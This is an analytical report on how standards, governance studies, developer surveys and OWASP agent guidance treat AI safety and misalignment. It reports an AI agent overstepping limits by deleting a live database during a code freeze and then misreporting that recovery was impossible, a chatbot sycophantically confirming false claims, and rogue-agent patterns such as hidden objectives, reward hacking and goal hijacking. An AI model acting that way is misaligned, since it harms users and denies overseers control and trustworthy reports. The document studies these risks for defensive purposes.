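NIST has compared its own framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and found many counterparts. For example, it matches its recommendation on periodic reviews to the standard's clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, and the inventory of AI systems to guidance on recording data, tools, computing resources and staff. A company that has followed one document has therefore done much of the work for the other, and is likely to have the same gaps.

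ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and NIST has also matched it to the four functions. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, ISO/IEC 5338 describes the life cycle of an AI system, and ISO/IEC 5339 offers guidance for AI applications. Companies seek certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 rather than for these related standards.

### A 60-person firm and its chatbot

Suppose the payroll firm has 60 employees and runs its support chatbot on a rented model. The supermarket chain has asked for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the firm's head of operations sets out to get one.

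She limits the scope to the support chatbot, which leaves out the tool that ranks job applicants, probably the firm's riskiest system. The standard allows a limited scope as long as the firm states it clearly, but a customer who sees only the word "certified" may assume the certification covers more than it does.

Next she assesses the risks with a developer and the head of customer support. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, multiply the two numbers, and agree to act on any result of 10 or more. The standard requires the firm to have criteria but does not prescribe this scale or threshold, which are invented for this example.

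| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a wrong tax deadline | 4 | 3 | 12 | Check answers against approved documents |
| The chatbot shows a customer someone else's records | 2 | 5 | 10 | Restrict which records it can read |
| The chatbot insults a customer | 2 | 2 | 4 | Accept the risk |
| The chatbot agrees with a customer's mistake to please them | 3 | 4 | 12 | Test for it and send disputes to staff |

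The fourth risk is on the list only because the head of support had read some of the logs. Customers who insisted that they had already submitted a month's payroll were sometimes told that they had, even though the firm's records showed no submission. This is sycophancy, the example of misalignment that MIRI gave to NIST, but the people at the meeting can list it without knowing the word "misalignment". If the head of support had missed the meeting, the list would have had three risks and could still have satisfied the standard.

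The impact assessment offers a second opportunity. The head of operations considers who would be harmed if the chatbot were wrong, and realises that a false confirmation could leave 300 cashiers without their wages on payday. That should persuade her to take the problem seriously. But the assessment examines a system's effects on people, and the wages are equally late whether the model lacked the right information or favoured an answer that would please the user. The firm can therefore complete this step without finding out which was the cause.

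She then chooses controls and writes a statement of applicability, which explains why the firm has adopted or omitted each control in the annex. Some controls concern suppliers, so she could ask the model's provider whether it tests for sycophancy or deception. NIST similarly recommends reviewing the system cards and model cards that come with other companies' models. A firm of 60 people has little power to demand more than a frontier developer already publishes.

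The developer writes 50 test questions in which a customer confidently states something false. The chatbot agrees with the customer in nine of them. After the developer rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions, it agrees in three. The team records both results and arranges for a person to handle any conversation in which the customer contradicts the firm's records. These steps make the product less dangerous, but they don't correct the underlying model's tendency to agree with false statements.

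The firm needs an internal auditor who is not checking their own work, so the finance manager does the audit. She samples the records and finds that the team skipped one monthly review of complaints. Management notes the failure and sets a new date.

Finally, an outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and compares the records with what the firm said it would do. Since sycophancy is on the risk list, the auditor can ask to see the 50 questions and the results. The list has only three risks, and the auditor would find a method, scores, decisions and evidence for each. No requirement mentions a model's aims, so the auditor would have no basis for faulting the firm for leaving them off the list.

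A careful auditor might still notice the problem if the complaints log contained, say, a dozen false confirmations. The auditor could then object that the firm had ignored its own evidence when it assessed the risks. That objection would be to the firm's method, however, and it would depend on customers having complained, which few would do if the model succeeded in pleasing them.

There are good reasons to let each company choose which risks to address. One standard has to serve hospitals, banks and payroll firms, whose problems differ. A compulsory test for misalignment would also be hard to write, since frontier developers worry that models can recognise when they are being tested. Small firms might respond with paperwork that nobody believed in. But the standard already requires a company to justify leaving out a control, and instead of a test it could require a sentence on whether the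 company had considered that a model might pursue the wrong aim.

The certificate gives the supermarket chain reason to think that the payroll firm manages its chatbot systematically. That is useful, because many companies do not. But it does not show how often the chatbot is wrong, and a firm with a poor chatbot and excellent records could obtain one.

### Assessing the product instead

UL Solutions, which tests and certifies the safety of products, offers a certificate for an AI product itself. The criteria are in UL 3115, the "Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products", published on 31 October 2025. UL Solutions says that its assessments focus on robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. "Safety" is thus the name for both the whole assessment and one of its nine areas of focus, much as "responsible AI"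 and "AI safety" overlap elsewhere. The list does not include misalignment or loss of control.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a payroll firm follows a process. A UL 3115 certificate would concern the chatbot that the supermarket's staff use, which in principle is closer to what a customer wants to know. UL Solutions says the criteria apply to a product before and during deployment.

The difference is smaller in practice. Robert Slone of UL Solutions said in an interview that the company currently does these assessments "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Customers submit documents showing how they built their AI systems. Physical testing matters little for a chatbot, but an assessor who only reads documents doesn't talk to the chatbot either, and so depends on the tests that the manufacturer chose to run and write up. Slone also said that the company emphasises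 continued monitoring and recertification because AI systems change over time. This suits rented models, which a provider may update after the first assessment.

The early certificates are little guide to how UL would treat a support chatbot. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two on 12 March, one for an energy management system made by Qcells and the other for Omniconn Platform 4.0, which manages buildings. The engineers' idea of safety clearly applies to both, since a bad decision could affect power or cooling. The criteria refer to AI-based products in general, and a purely digital product would be a better test of what UL means by safety when there is no physical hazard.

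### What a thousand documents cover

Individual standards could be unrepresentative, so researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified more than 950 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents by the risks they covered (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*). The documents came from AGORA, CSET's archive.

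To save time, the researchers tried five language models on six documents and compared the results with those of six human reviewers, according to CSET. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify the whole collection. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* extended the exercise to more than 1,000 documents.

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
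|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The payroll firm's security and privacy staff would find the left-hand column familiar. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, suggests that coverage may reflect how mature a topic is, whether legal or technical tools exist for it, and how easily it fits established regulation. All three would help explain why privacy and security get more coverage than a newer problem such as multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact.

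The classification has a category for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which is close to misalignment. That category is in neither column, so its coverage lies between the two groups. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's written summary gives no separate figure for it. The published ranking therefore does not show that governments and standards bodies ignore misalignment, or that they deal with it well.

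Even the ranking is approximate. Most of the documents are English-language proposals from US government bodies, mostly federal ones. A bill that never passed can count as much as a law in force. The language model also tended to mark a risk as covered if the document contained language about governance. "Governance failure", which ranked near the top, is the category most open to that mistake. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation is still under way and that it relies on spot checks in the meantime.

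Other work from the same group gives another reason for caution. When Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract safety measures from documents, the models sometimes invented measures, merged them or left them out. The models were more useful for suggesting how to classify a measure, but a person reviewed every suggestion. Reviewing every judgement about 1,000 documents would use up most of the time saved.

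A smaller comparison from 2026 used the opposite approach. One analyst chose 21 prominent documents, including the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the frontier developers' policies, and scored each on 29 kinds of risk. A document scored 0 if it did not address the risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it had some provisions for reducing it, and 3 if it also had means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and 2% of the scores were 3s.

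Alignment and control had the highest average score of the eight broad categories in that comparison, at 1.04. This partly reflects the choice of documents. The analyst selected some for their relevance to frontier AI, and the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 2.3 in the category, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. The scores are also one person's judgements under a deliberately strict rule that gave little credit for general statements. The language model in the larger study tended to be too lenient.

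Although the selection favoured the subject, the average of 1.04 means that a typical document did little more than mention it. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, a narrower risk in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, scored close to zero across all 21 documents.

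## 2025: developers are asked what AI safety means

Laws, standards and company policies show what organisations have agreed to call AI safety, but not what a developer has in mind while connecting a model to a product. In most earlier studies, researchers asked practitioners about fairness, privacy or ethics. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues asked about "AI safety" by name in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). They later revised the study and retitled it *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025).

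Downstream developers build software on models that others have trained, as the payroll firm's developers do. The study is therefore the most direct evidence of what ordinary software companies mean by AI safety, although its questions limit what the answers can show.

### Interviews, a survey and a database

Gao and colleagues began by interviewing developers. They contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Seventeen booked an interview and 13 turned up. The researchers found five more people through their own contacts. Two of the 18 gave no useful answers, so the analysis covers 16. Each interview took about an hour.

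Seven of the 16 worked for large organisations, three for medium-sized ones and five for small ones, and one was an open-source developer. Only two worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage to property or the environment. In these respects they resemble the staff of ordinary software companies, but they probably differ in education, since nine of the 16 said they had a PhD.

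The researchers then surveyed 86 practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had recruited 130 but removed 44 who had too little experience, described their projects unconvincingly or failed an attention check. Finally, they downloaded all 874 cases in the AI Incident Database as of 13 January 2025. The database collects publicly submitted cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, along with news reports about them.

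### What the developers named

The interviewers asked an open question about each stage of the work: choosing a model, building and testing the product, and running it. For example, they asked what "potential AI safety issues" the developer would consider when selecting a model.

One developer wanted to stop a company's internal data from reaching another company through a rented model. Another mentioned "memorisation of data or just leakages in general", meaning a model might repeat personal information from its training data. A third worried more about offensive replies when a model talked to customers than when only staff used it. Other answers included illegal output, hallucinations, jailbreaks and buggy code.

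Gao and colleagues grouped the answers into eight concerns. They asked the survey respondents to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5, and two researchers used the same concerns to label the incidents.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
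| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Risky content in the data used to adapt a model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Risky content in the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Unsafe storage or transfer of data and models | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

The incident percentages add up to more than 100 because one incident could involve several problems.

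Harmful output and unreliability were prominent in both the interviews and the incidents. Irresponsible use had the lowest score in the survey, yet it appears in almost a third of the incidents, including cases where employers let software decide whom to lay off without anyone checking the decision. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to how people use their products.

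That may be right, but the comparison is rough. About 43% of the incidents involved computer vision, compared with 15% of the survey respondents' projects, and one incident in five involved a safety-critical system. A driverless car running a red light counts as a reliability failure, but a chatbot developer has little reason to mention it in an interview.

The survey scores are even less useful for ranking the concerns. All eight averages lie between 4.21 and 4.56, so respondents called nearly everything very important. They could do this without choosing between concerns, so the scores do not show which problem developers would fix first if they had little time.

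Gao and colleagues also found that 15.1% of incidents involved both an unreliable model and irresponsible use. About 15.5% would involve both if the two problems were unrelated, so the overlap is no evidence that they are linked. The researchers nevertheless take it as a sign that companies widely adopt unreliable software for purposes its makers never intended.

### Why leaks rarely become incidents

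Half the interviewees raised data leaks, which account for only 18 of the 874 incidents. Gao and colleagues attribute this gap to the database recording what users can see, which is a better explanation than developers worrying too much about privacy.

Suppose the payroll firm adapts its hiring tool using old job applications and forgets to remove the applicants' home addresses. Unlike a pedestrian who sees a car run a red light, the applicants would have no way of knowing. If the tool later ranked women lower because of patterns in those applications, a newspaper might report the biased ranking, and the database would then record the biased output but not the data that caused it.

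Companies also have little reason to publicise a leak. Samsung's case became public because a magazine reported it. If an employee pastes a salary file into a chatbot and tells nobody, the database has no record of it. The 2.1% therefore reflects only leaks that became public and that somebody submitted, which may be far fewer than the number that happen.

Misalignment would be just as hard to find there. A researcher using the eight concerns to label the cashier's wrong answer about sick pay would most likely call it a reliability failure, whatever its cause.

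### Testing a model, or trusting its maker

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for safety problems, but they meant very different things by testing. One team picked questions at random and read the answers. Others combined automatic scores with human review, or used a second language model to judge the first one's output. A developer of speech-recognition software for children in rural areas worked with local organisations to collect recordings of additional accents that the product handled poorly.

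Suppliers and security advisers had been recommending some of the safeguards that developers described. One interviewee ran answers through Llama Guard, Meta's downloadable classifier. Another hid bank customers' details before the data reached the model, and a third rewrote prompts to keep a chatbot polite. Some safeguards were more formal than others. Company policy required one developer to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team relied on a spoken agreement not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office.

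In the survey, respondents tested for bad model behaviour more often (about 3.2 on a four-point scale) than for misuse (just under 3). They collected user feedback less often than they did anything else on the list, and 12.8% never collected it. Some developers thought collecting feedback was not a software engineer's job. Yet feedback is one of the few ways to find out whether customers rely on a product too much or use it for something it cannot do.

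Checks were weakest at the start, when developers chose a model. Only five of the 16 interviewees described reading up on a model's ethical record or robustness, for instance in research papers or benchmark results. Three looked at what was in the datasets, and three considered which information would be sensitive for their users.

Eight interviewees relied on other companies to follow good practice. One open-source developer said that many people chose Meta's models, and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

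A well-known supplier such as Meta may well do more testing than a small firm could, but it cannot test a payroll product it has never seen. If the payroll firm assumes its supplier has dealt with safety, and the supplier assumes its customers will test their own products, nobody checks the product's advice about sick pay.

The finding that early checks are weak has less evidence behind it than the rest. To keep the questionnaire short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded all three checks at the model-selection stage. They also report no survey score for trusting other companies, although exactly half of the interviewees had mentioned it. Both findings therefore come only from interviews with 16 people.

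In the survey, 96% of respondents rated checking the content of a model's original training data as very or extremely important. Only three interviewees described examining any dataset. The respondents and interviewees were different people, so the gap does not prove hypocrisy, and many developers could not check the data if they tried. Some models on Hugging Face come with a description of their training data, but a firm that rents a frontier developer's model usually has to trust the developer about the data.

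### Obstacles, and a proposed checklist

More than four-fifths of respondents agreed that models were hard to interpret and poorly documented by suppliers, and that they themselves lacked knowledge and were short of staff. One interviewee complained that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Another worked under a rule against "untrusted" third-party software libraries, but the rule did not define "untrusted", so the team had to decide for itself. A developer at a medium-sized company said there was no AI safety specialist to ask.

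One developer reported testing for problems that were already visible but not for unexpected ones. More staff would not solve this problem. An alignment researcher would recognise it, because a model that had learned the wrong aim might still behave well on every test its developers thought to write.

Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of specific actions, kept up to date by researchers and policymakers. They accept safety engineers' warning that a checklist cannot replace a proper hazard analysis, but argue that small companies and open-source projects often have nothing. For the payroll firm, a page listing what to check before choosing a model would be a real improvement. But a checklist drawn only from these interviews would not mention a model's aims, and a company that completed it could feel it had covered AI safety.

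### Superintelligence was outside the interview

None of the eight concerns is about misalignment or loss of control, but the interviewers steered people away from the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence might one day outpace human understanding and control. The absence of these concerns is therefore not evidence that developers never think about them.

Gao and colleagues put superintelligence and carbon emissions outside the scope of their study, and write that the interviewees "organically" talked about concrete engineering failures. Most of the 16 may have had no interest in superintelligence, and the interviewers may have discouraged the few who did. The published results don't show how many people would have raised loss of control if nobody had changed the subject.

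The survey and the incident database have the same limit. Survey respondents could rate only concerns that had come up in the interviews, and the researchers labelled incidents with the same list. Gao and colleagues present this consistency as a strength, and it does make the three sets of figures comparable. But the survey and the database cannot confirm that the list is complete, so the 16 interviews are the study's only source on what developers mean by "AI safety".

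The researchers stopped recruiting partly because no new themes appeared after the thirteenth interview. This is a sensible test of whether they had heard enough about the subjects they allowed, but it doesn't cover a subject they had excluded.

Even without mentioning superintelligence, developers could have described misalignment, such as a support chatbot that told customers what they wanted to hear or an agent that closed pay queries without answering them. Neither requires an AI smarter than people. If anyone did describe such a case, it probably ended up under reliability, where readers of the results cannot tell it from an ordinary bug.

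Recruitment also matters because people with Hugging Face accounts often download models, inspect them and train them further, whereas many ordinary companies send text to a rented model and get text back. This may explain why training data came up so often as a concern. Only 2.55% of the people contacted agreed to an interview, and those who did may have cared about safety more than most. Survey respondents were less experienced, and 47% had worked with deep learning for only one or two years.

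All the practices are self-reported. The interviewers asked about concerns before practices, which Gao and colleagues say helped keep the answers close to real experience. But this order could also have made the answers less accurate, because someone who has just told an interviewer that leaks are a serious worry may feel obliged to name a safeguard against them.

The study still supports the conclusion that developers asked about "AI safety" readily mention privacy, bias, hallucination and misuse, and do not seem to find the term strange. It does not support the stronger claim that they have considered loss of control and dismissed it.

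### From "AI safety" to "AI failures"

Gao and colleagues published the study on 25 March 2025 and revised it on 26 March and 17 July. All three versions had "AI Safety" in the title. The retitled version reports the same survey and incidents but replaces the word "safety" in many places.

| Subject | Earlier version | Retitled version |
|---|---|---|
| What pre-trained models bring with them | "unique safety challenges" | "failure modes" |
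| What developers are well aware of | "AI safety concerns" | "potential AI failures" |
| Trouble understanding the rules | "Safety policy interpretation gap" | "Risk management interpretation gap" |
| Conflict with a model's performance | "Performance safety tradeoffs" | "Performance failure mitigation tradeoffs" |
| Number of interviewees in the abstract | 18 | 16 |

Gao and colleagues say the terminology of safety has "fractured", with engineers, security researchers and people worried about existential risk using the word differently. To avoid the ambiguity, they chose "AI failure", which they define as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that results in immediate technical harm. They say they had used "AI safety" in the interviews because it was the prevailing term.

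The new title describes the results more accurately, since most of the eight concerns would not count as safety problems under a strict engineering definition. But the study is valuable here because the interviewees were asked about AI safety, so their answers show what they associate with that term. Someone who reads only the retitled abstract would not learn this. The paper is now about failures, but the developers quoted in it still talk about a model being "safe enough."

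The study's definition of a failure also covers more than the interviews did. It includes any unintended behaviour that does immediate harm, which would cover the payroll agent's unanswered queries but exclude sabotage inside an AI laboratory that made a catastrophe more likely years later. Everyday misalignment is therefore within the study's stated subject, even though it doesn't appear by name in any of the themes in the results.

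The retitled version cites UL Solutions' UL 3115 and notes that it covers purely digital products, such as customer-service software built on a language model. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that industry now treats bias and technical flaws in such software as product safety issues. UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, was extending the word "safety" to chatbots while academic researchers were giving it up because it had become too broad.

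### Where ideas of harm come from

Gao and colleagues recorded what developers worry about, but not why. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velázquez (2025) proposes to study the reasons. The idea came from teaching AI ethics to practitioners at a prominent AI organisation. Some were most concerned about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others replied that bias and overreliance on AI were more immediate. Their arguments often mirrored opposing stories in the media.

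The anecdote is a useful corrective to the eight concerns because some practitioners raised advanced AI at once when nobody had ruled out the subject. But they worked for an AI organisation, and one class is too little evidence to estimate how many developers at a payroll firm would do the same.

De Miguel Velázquez argues that checklists and impact assessments assume everyone who fills them in understands harm the same way. But personal experience, the employer's habits and news coverage may all affect what people write down. On the payroll firm's impact assessment, a developer who had just read about a data breach might list mostly data leaks, while a colleague whose job application had once been rejected by a faulty filter might start with the hiring tool. The checklist that Gao and colleagues recommend would have the same problem wherever it left room for judgement.

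The proposal also gives a reason to take irresponsible use more seriously. In earlier work, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that 69% of real-world AI harms occurred in interactions between people and AI, but less than 10% of safety evaluations in 2024 covered such harms. Most evaluations test the model by itself. A language model can score almost perfectly on medical questions but do worse when members of the public ask it about their symptoms.

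*Beyond Templates* is a three-page study plan, published in October 2025, and has no results yet. De Miguel Velázquez plans to run an online survey and interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, then analyse the language practitioners use. The study will give priority to people who design safety evaluations or do responsible-AI work, so it may reach few ordinary developers. It will also ask specifically about harms from interaction between people and AI, so practitioners who worry mostly about what an agent does when nobody is watching might have little chance to discuss that.

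### What AI experts knew about alignment

Developers who do not mention misalignment may never have come across the research on it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew four ideas from alignment research. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This table shows the share of respondents who had never heard of each idea, or had only heard of it.

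| Idea | What it means | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival | 63% | 70% |
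| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

Of the AI experts surveyed, 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well, and others knew a little about it or had at least heard of it. Field's abstract incorrectly states that only 21% had heard of it. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the experts had little or no idea what it meant.

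Specialised terms are often obscure outside their own field, so a developer at a payroll firm who has never heard of scalable oversight isn't necessarily ill-informed. Of the same experts, 43% had either never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, or knew it only by name.

Field also asked the experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and compared the answers of safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. These are the average answers for six of the statements.

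| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
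| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry professionals were the most inclined to regard AI as a tool and to think people exaggerated catastrophic risk. They were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, and on average they slightly disagreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Their views on AI self-preservation were close to those of the safety researchers. Many of the experts seem to have accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since 51% of the whole sample agreed that such drives would emerge.

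These averages come from very few people. Field reports that 16.3% of respondents worked in industry and 9.3% in AI safety. The occupational percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, but they do out of 86, which would mean 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. About 10% of the people invited took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. The industry group consisted of AI engineers and researchers and may have included staff of frontier developers, so it does not represent ordinary software companies well.

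Field suggests that people may be sceptical about catastrophic risk more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with it. Among experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about advanced AI are more likely to read about it, and including safety researchers in the sample would by itself strengthen the pattern. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

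Field's survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Afterwards the participants were slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to show that the reading had any effect. This suggests that a company could not close the gap by sending its developers an article, but it is weak evidence about what a proper course might do.

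Field's questions have the opposite limit from those of Gao and colleagues, since all nine statements concern advanced AI, its risks or its welfare, and none mentions privacy or bias. Some participants objected in the optional comments. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow damage to society from fake news and inequality.

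Neither survey shows whether a developer who worries about leaked salaries also worries about losing control of an agent, because neither asked the same people about both. A researcher could find out by asking developers what AI safety means to them, accepting any answer, including superintelligence, and only then showing them a list that includes both dangers.

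## 2025 to 2026: agents bring misalignment into company guidance as a security risk

If the payroll firm's chatbot gets a tax deadline wrong, the error does harm only when somebody believes it and acts on it, whereas an AI agent can act on its own wrong answer. As software companies began using agents to write code, search files and change records, the guidance written for these companies began to describe behaviour that alignment researchers would call misalignment.

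An agent is usually a language model running in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as "read record" and "delete record". The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or somebody stops it. The tools run under an account set up by the company and have that account's permissions.

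Suppose the payroll firm asks an agent to remove duplicate employee records. The agent mistakes two cashiers called Maria Santos for one person and deletes one of their records, so one of them isn't paid. The database accepts the command because the agent's account has permission to delete records. A guardrail that checks for hate speech or self-harm wouldn't block it, and the log would show a permitted action by an authorised user.

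An agent's mistakes also build up over a long job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. A chatbot with the same error rate would give one wrong answer in a hundred, and a customer might catch it.

SC Media quotes Dor Sarig, the chief executive of Pillar Security, as saying that companies used to keep their most sensitive data behind several layers of defence and now feed it directly to agents. Sarig's company sells AI security, but the Santos example shows the same problem, because the firm's defences are meant to keep strangers out and the agent already works inside them.

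### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests, a practice known as "vibe coding". Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the entire database despite the freeze.

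His company, SaaStr, gave its account in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, and ran destructive commands. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not restore one. This was false, and he got the data back.

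SaaStr had not realised that the app used one database for both testing and live data. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, and said staff had worked over the weekend to start separating test databases from live ones. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought users still could not enforce a true code freeze.

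Some reporters were less sympathetic to Lemkin. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes, so he could have checked what the agent told him. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, quotes Fast Company's view that the incident was not a catastrophic software failure and that vibe coders might misunderstand what agents can do.

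### OWASP's ten risks for agents

Five months later OWASP published a list for agents, to accompany its list for language-model applications. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The payroll examples in this table are invented.

| Entry | What goes wrong | At the payroll firm |
|---|---|---|
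| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Someone redirects the agent to an objective of their own | An email in the inbox changes what the agent is trying to do |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | It deletes live records while tidying old ones |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent gains more access than its task needs | A scheduling agent ends up with a payroll manager's rights |
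| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component from another company is malicious or altered | A tax-table plug-in contains hidden instructions |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A script for one report changes the server |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored information distorts later work | The agent "remembers" a bank account that was never valid |
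| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | A fake message approves a payment |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A wrong pay rate reaches tax, pensions and banking |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harm because the agent sounds convincing | A manager signs off a transfer that the agent calls "verified" |
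| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent leaves its intended role and acts harmfully or deceptively | It closes pay queries without answering them |

Most of the entries describe an attacker or a faulty component, which are familiar problems for security teams. The tenth entry, on rogue agents, is the closest to alignment research. OWASP defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" among people or other agents. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the review board, quotes this definition. The entry covers what an agent does after it begins to deviate, while other entries cover the attack that might have caused the deviation.

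PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, lists several patterns that resemble those in alignment papers. An agent may appear to comply while pursuing a hidden objective, or game the measure people use to judge it, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents may also collude, copy themselves, take over a trusted process, or keep misbehaving after someone removes the original malicious input. In one of PointGuard's scenarios, an agent told to cut costs deletes the company's backups because that saves the most money.

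Nobody has attacked that agent, and it isn't malicious towards the company, so it fits the examples better than the definition. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, uses the more accurate phrase "misaligned or compromised".

OWASP recommends seven kinds of protection against rogue agents, which the developer Velida, in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, quotes one by one:

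- keep signed logs of everything agents do, in a form that nobody can alter;
- confine each agent to a restricted environment with only the access it needs;
- monitor for unusual behaviour, if necessary with a second "watchdog" agent;
- have a kill switch, and a quick way to withdraw an agent's credentials;
- verify each agent's identity and compare its actions with a signed statement of its expected tools and goals;
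- repeat the checks while the agent is in service, for example with test tasks;
- require new checks and a person's approval before a stopped agent returns to work.

In their announcement of the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and give the "Replit meltdown" as their example. OWASP had dropped "Inadequate AI alignment" from its first list in 2023, but two years later it was writing about misalignment again, in a product that an ordinary company had bought.

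### Misalignment, a mistake or missing access controls?

OWASP's version of the Replit case is not fully reliable. Sotiropoulos's slides describe the lost data as Replit's own production database, but it belonged to Lemkin's app. They also describe the agent inventing a maintenance task for itself, while SaaStr describes it reacting to empty queries. The slides attribute the remark that the agent "hid it and lied about it" to Replit's chief executive, but Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, attributes it to Lemkin, the angry customer. The attribution matters because the remark is the main support for "concealment", and an admission by the company that ran the agent and could read its logs would have been better evidence.

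The missing access controls are the best-established part of the incident. The agent could reach live data during development, and only written instructions restricted it. If Replit had already separated the databases, the live records would have survived whatever the agent did. The missing controls explain why the command worked, but not why the agent issued it after eleven warnings.

An ordinary mistake could explain that. The agent may have misread the empty results as a sign that the database was already broken, and lost track of the freeze during a very long session. Its false claim about rollback also looks more like a hallucination than a cover-up. SaaStr says the agent had no access to the relevant documentation. A system trying to hide the damage would also have had little reason to exaggerate it. Fortune (2025) reports that, when questioned, the agent admitted to running unauthorised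 commands.

Other details fit misalignment better. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that the tool had also faked data. Invented data can make a broken app look finished, and a model might learn to produce it if its training rewarded work that appeared complete. The agent's own explanations cannot show whether it was misaligned, because they are text generated afterward and may have little to do with what produced the command.

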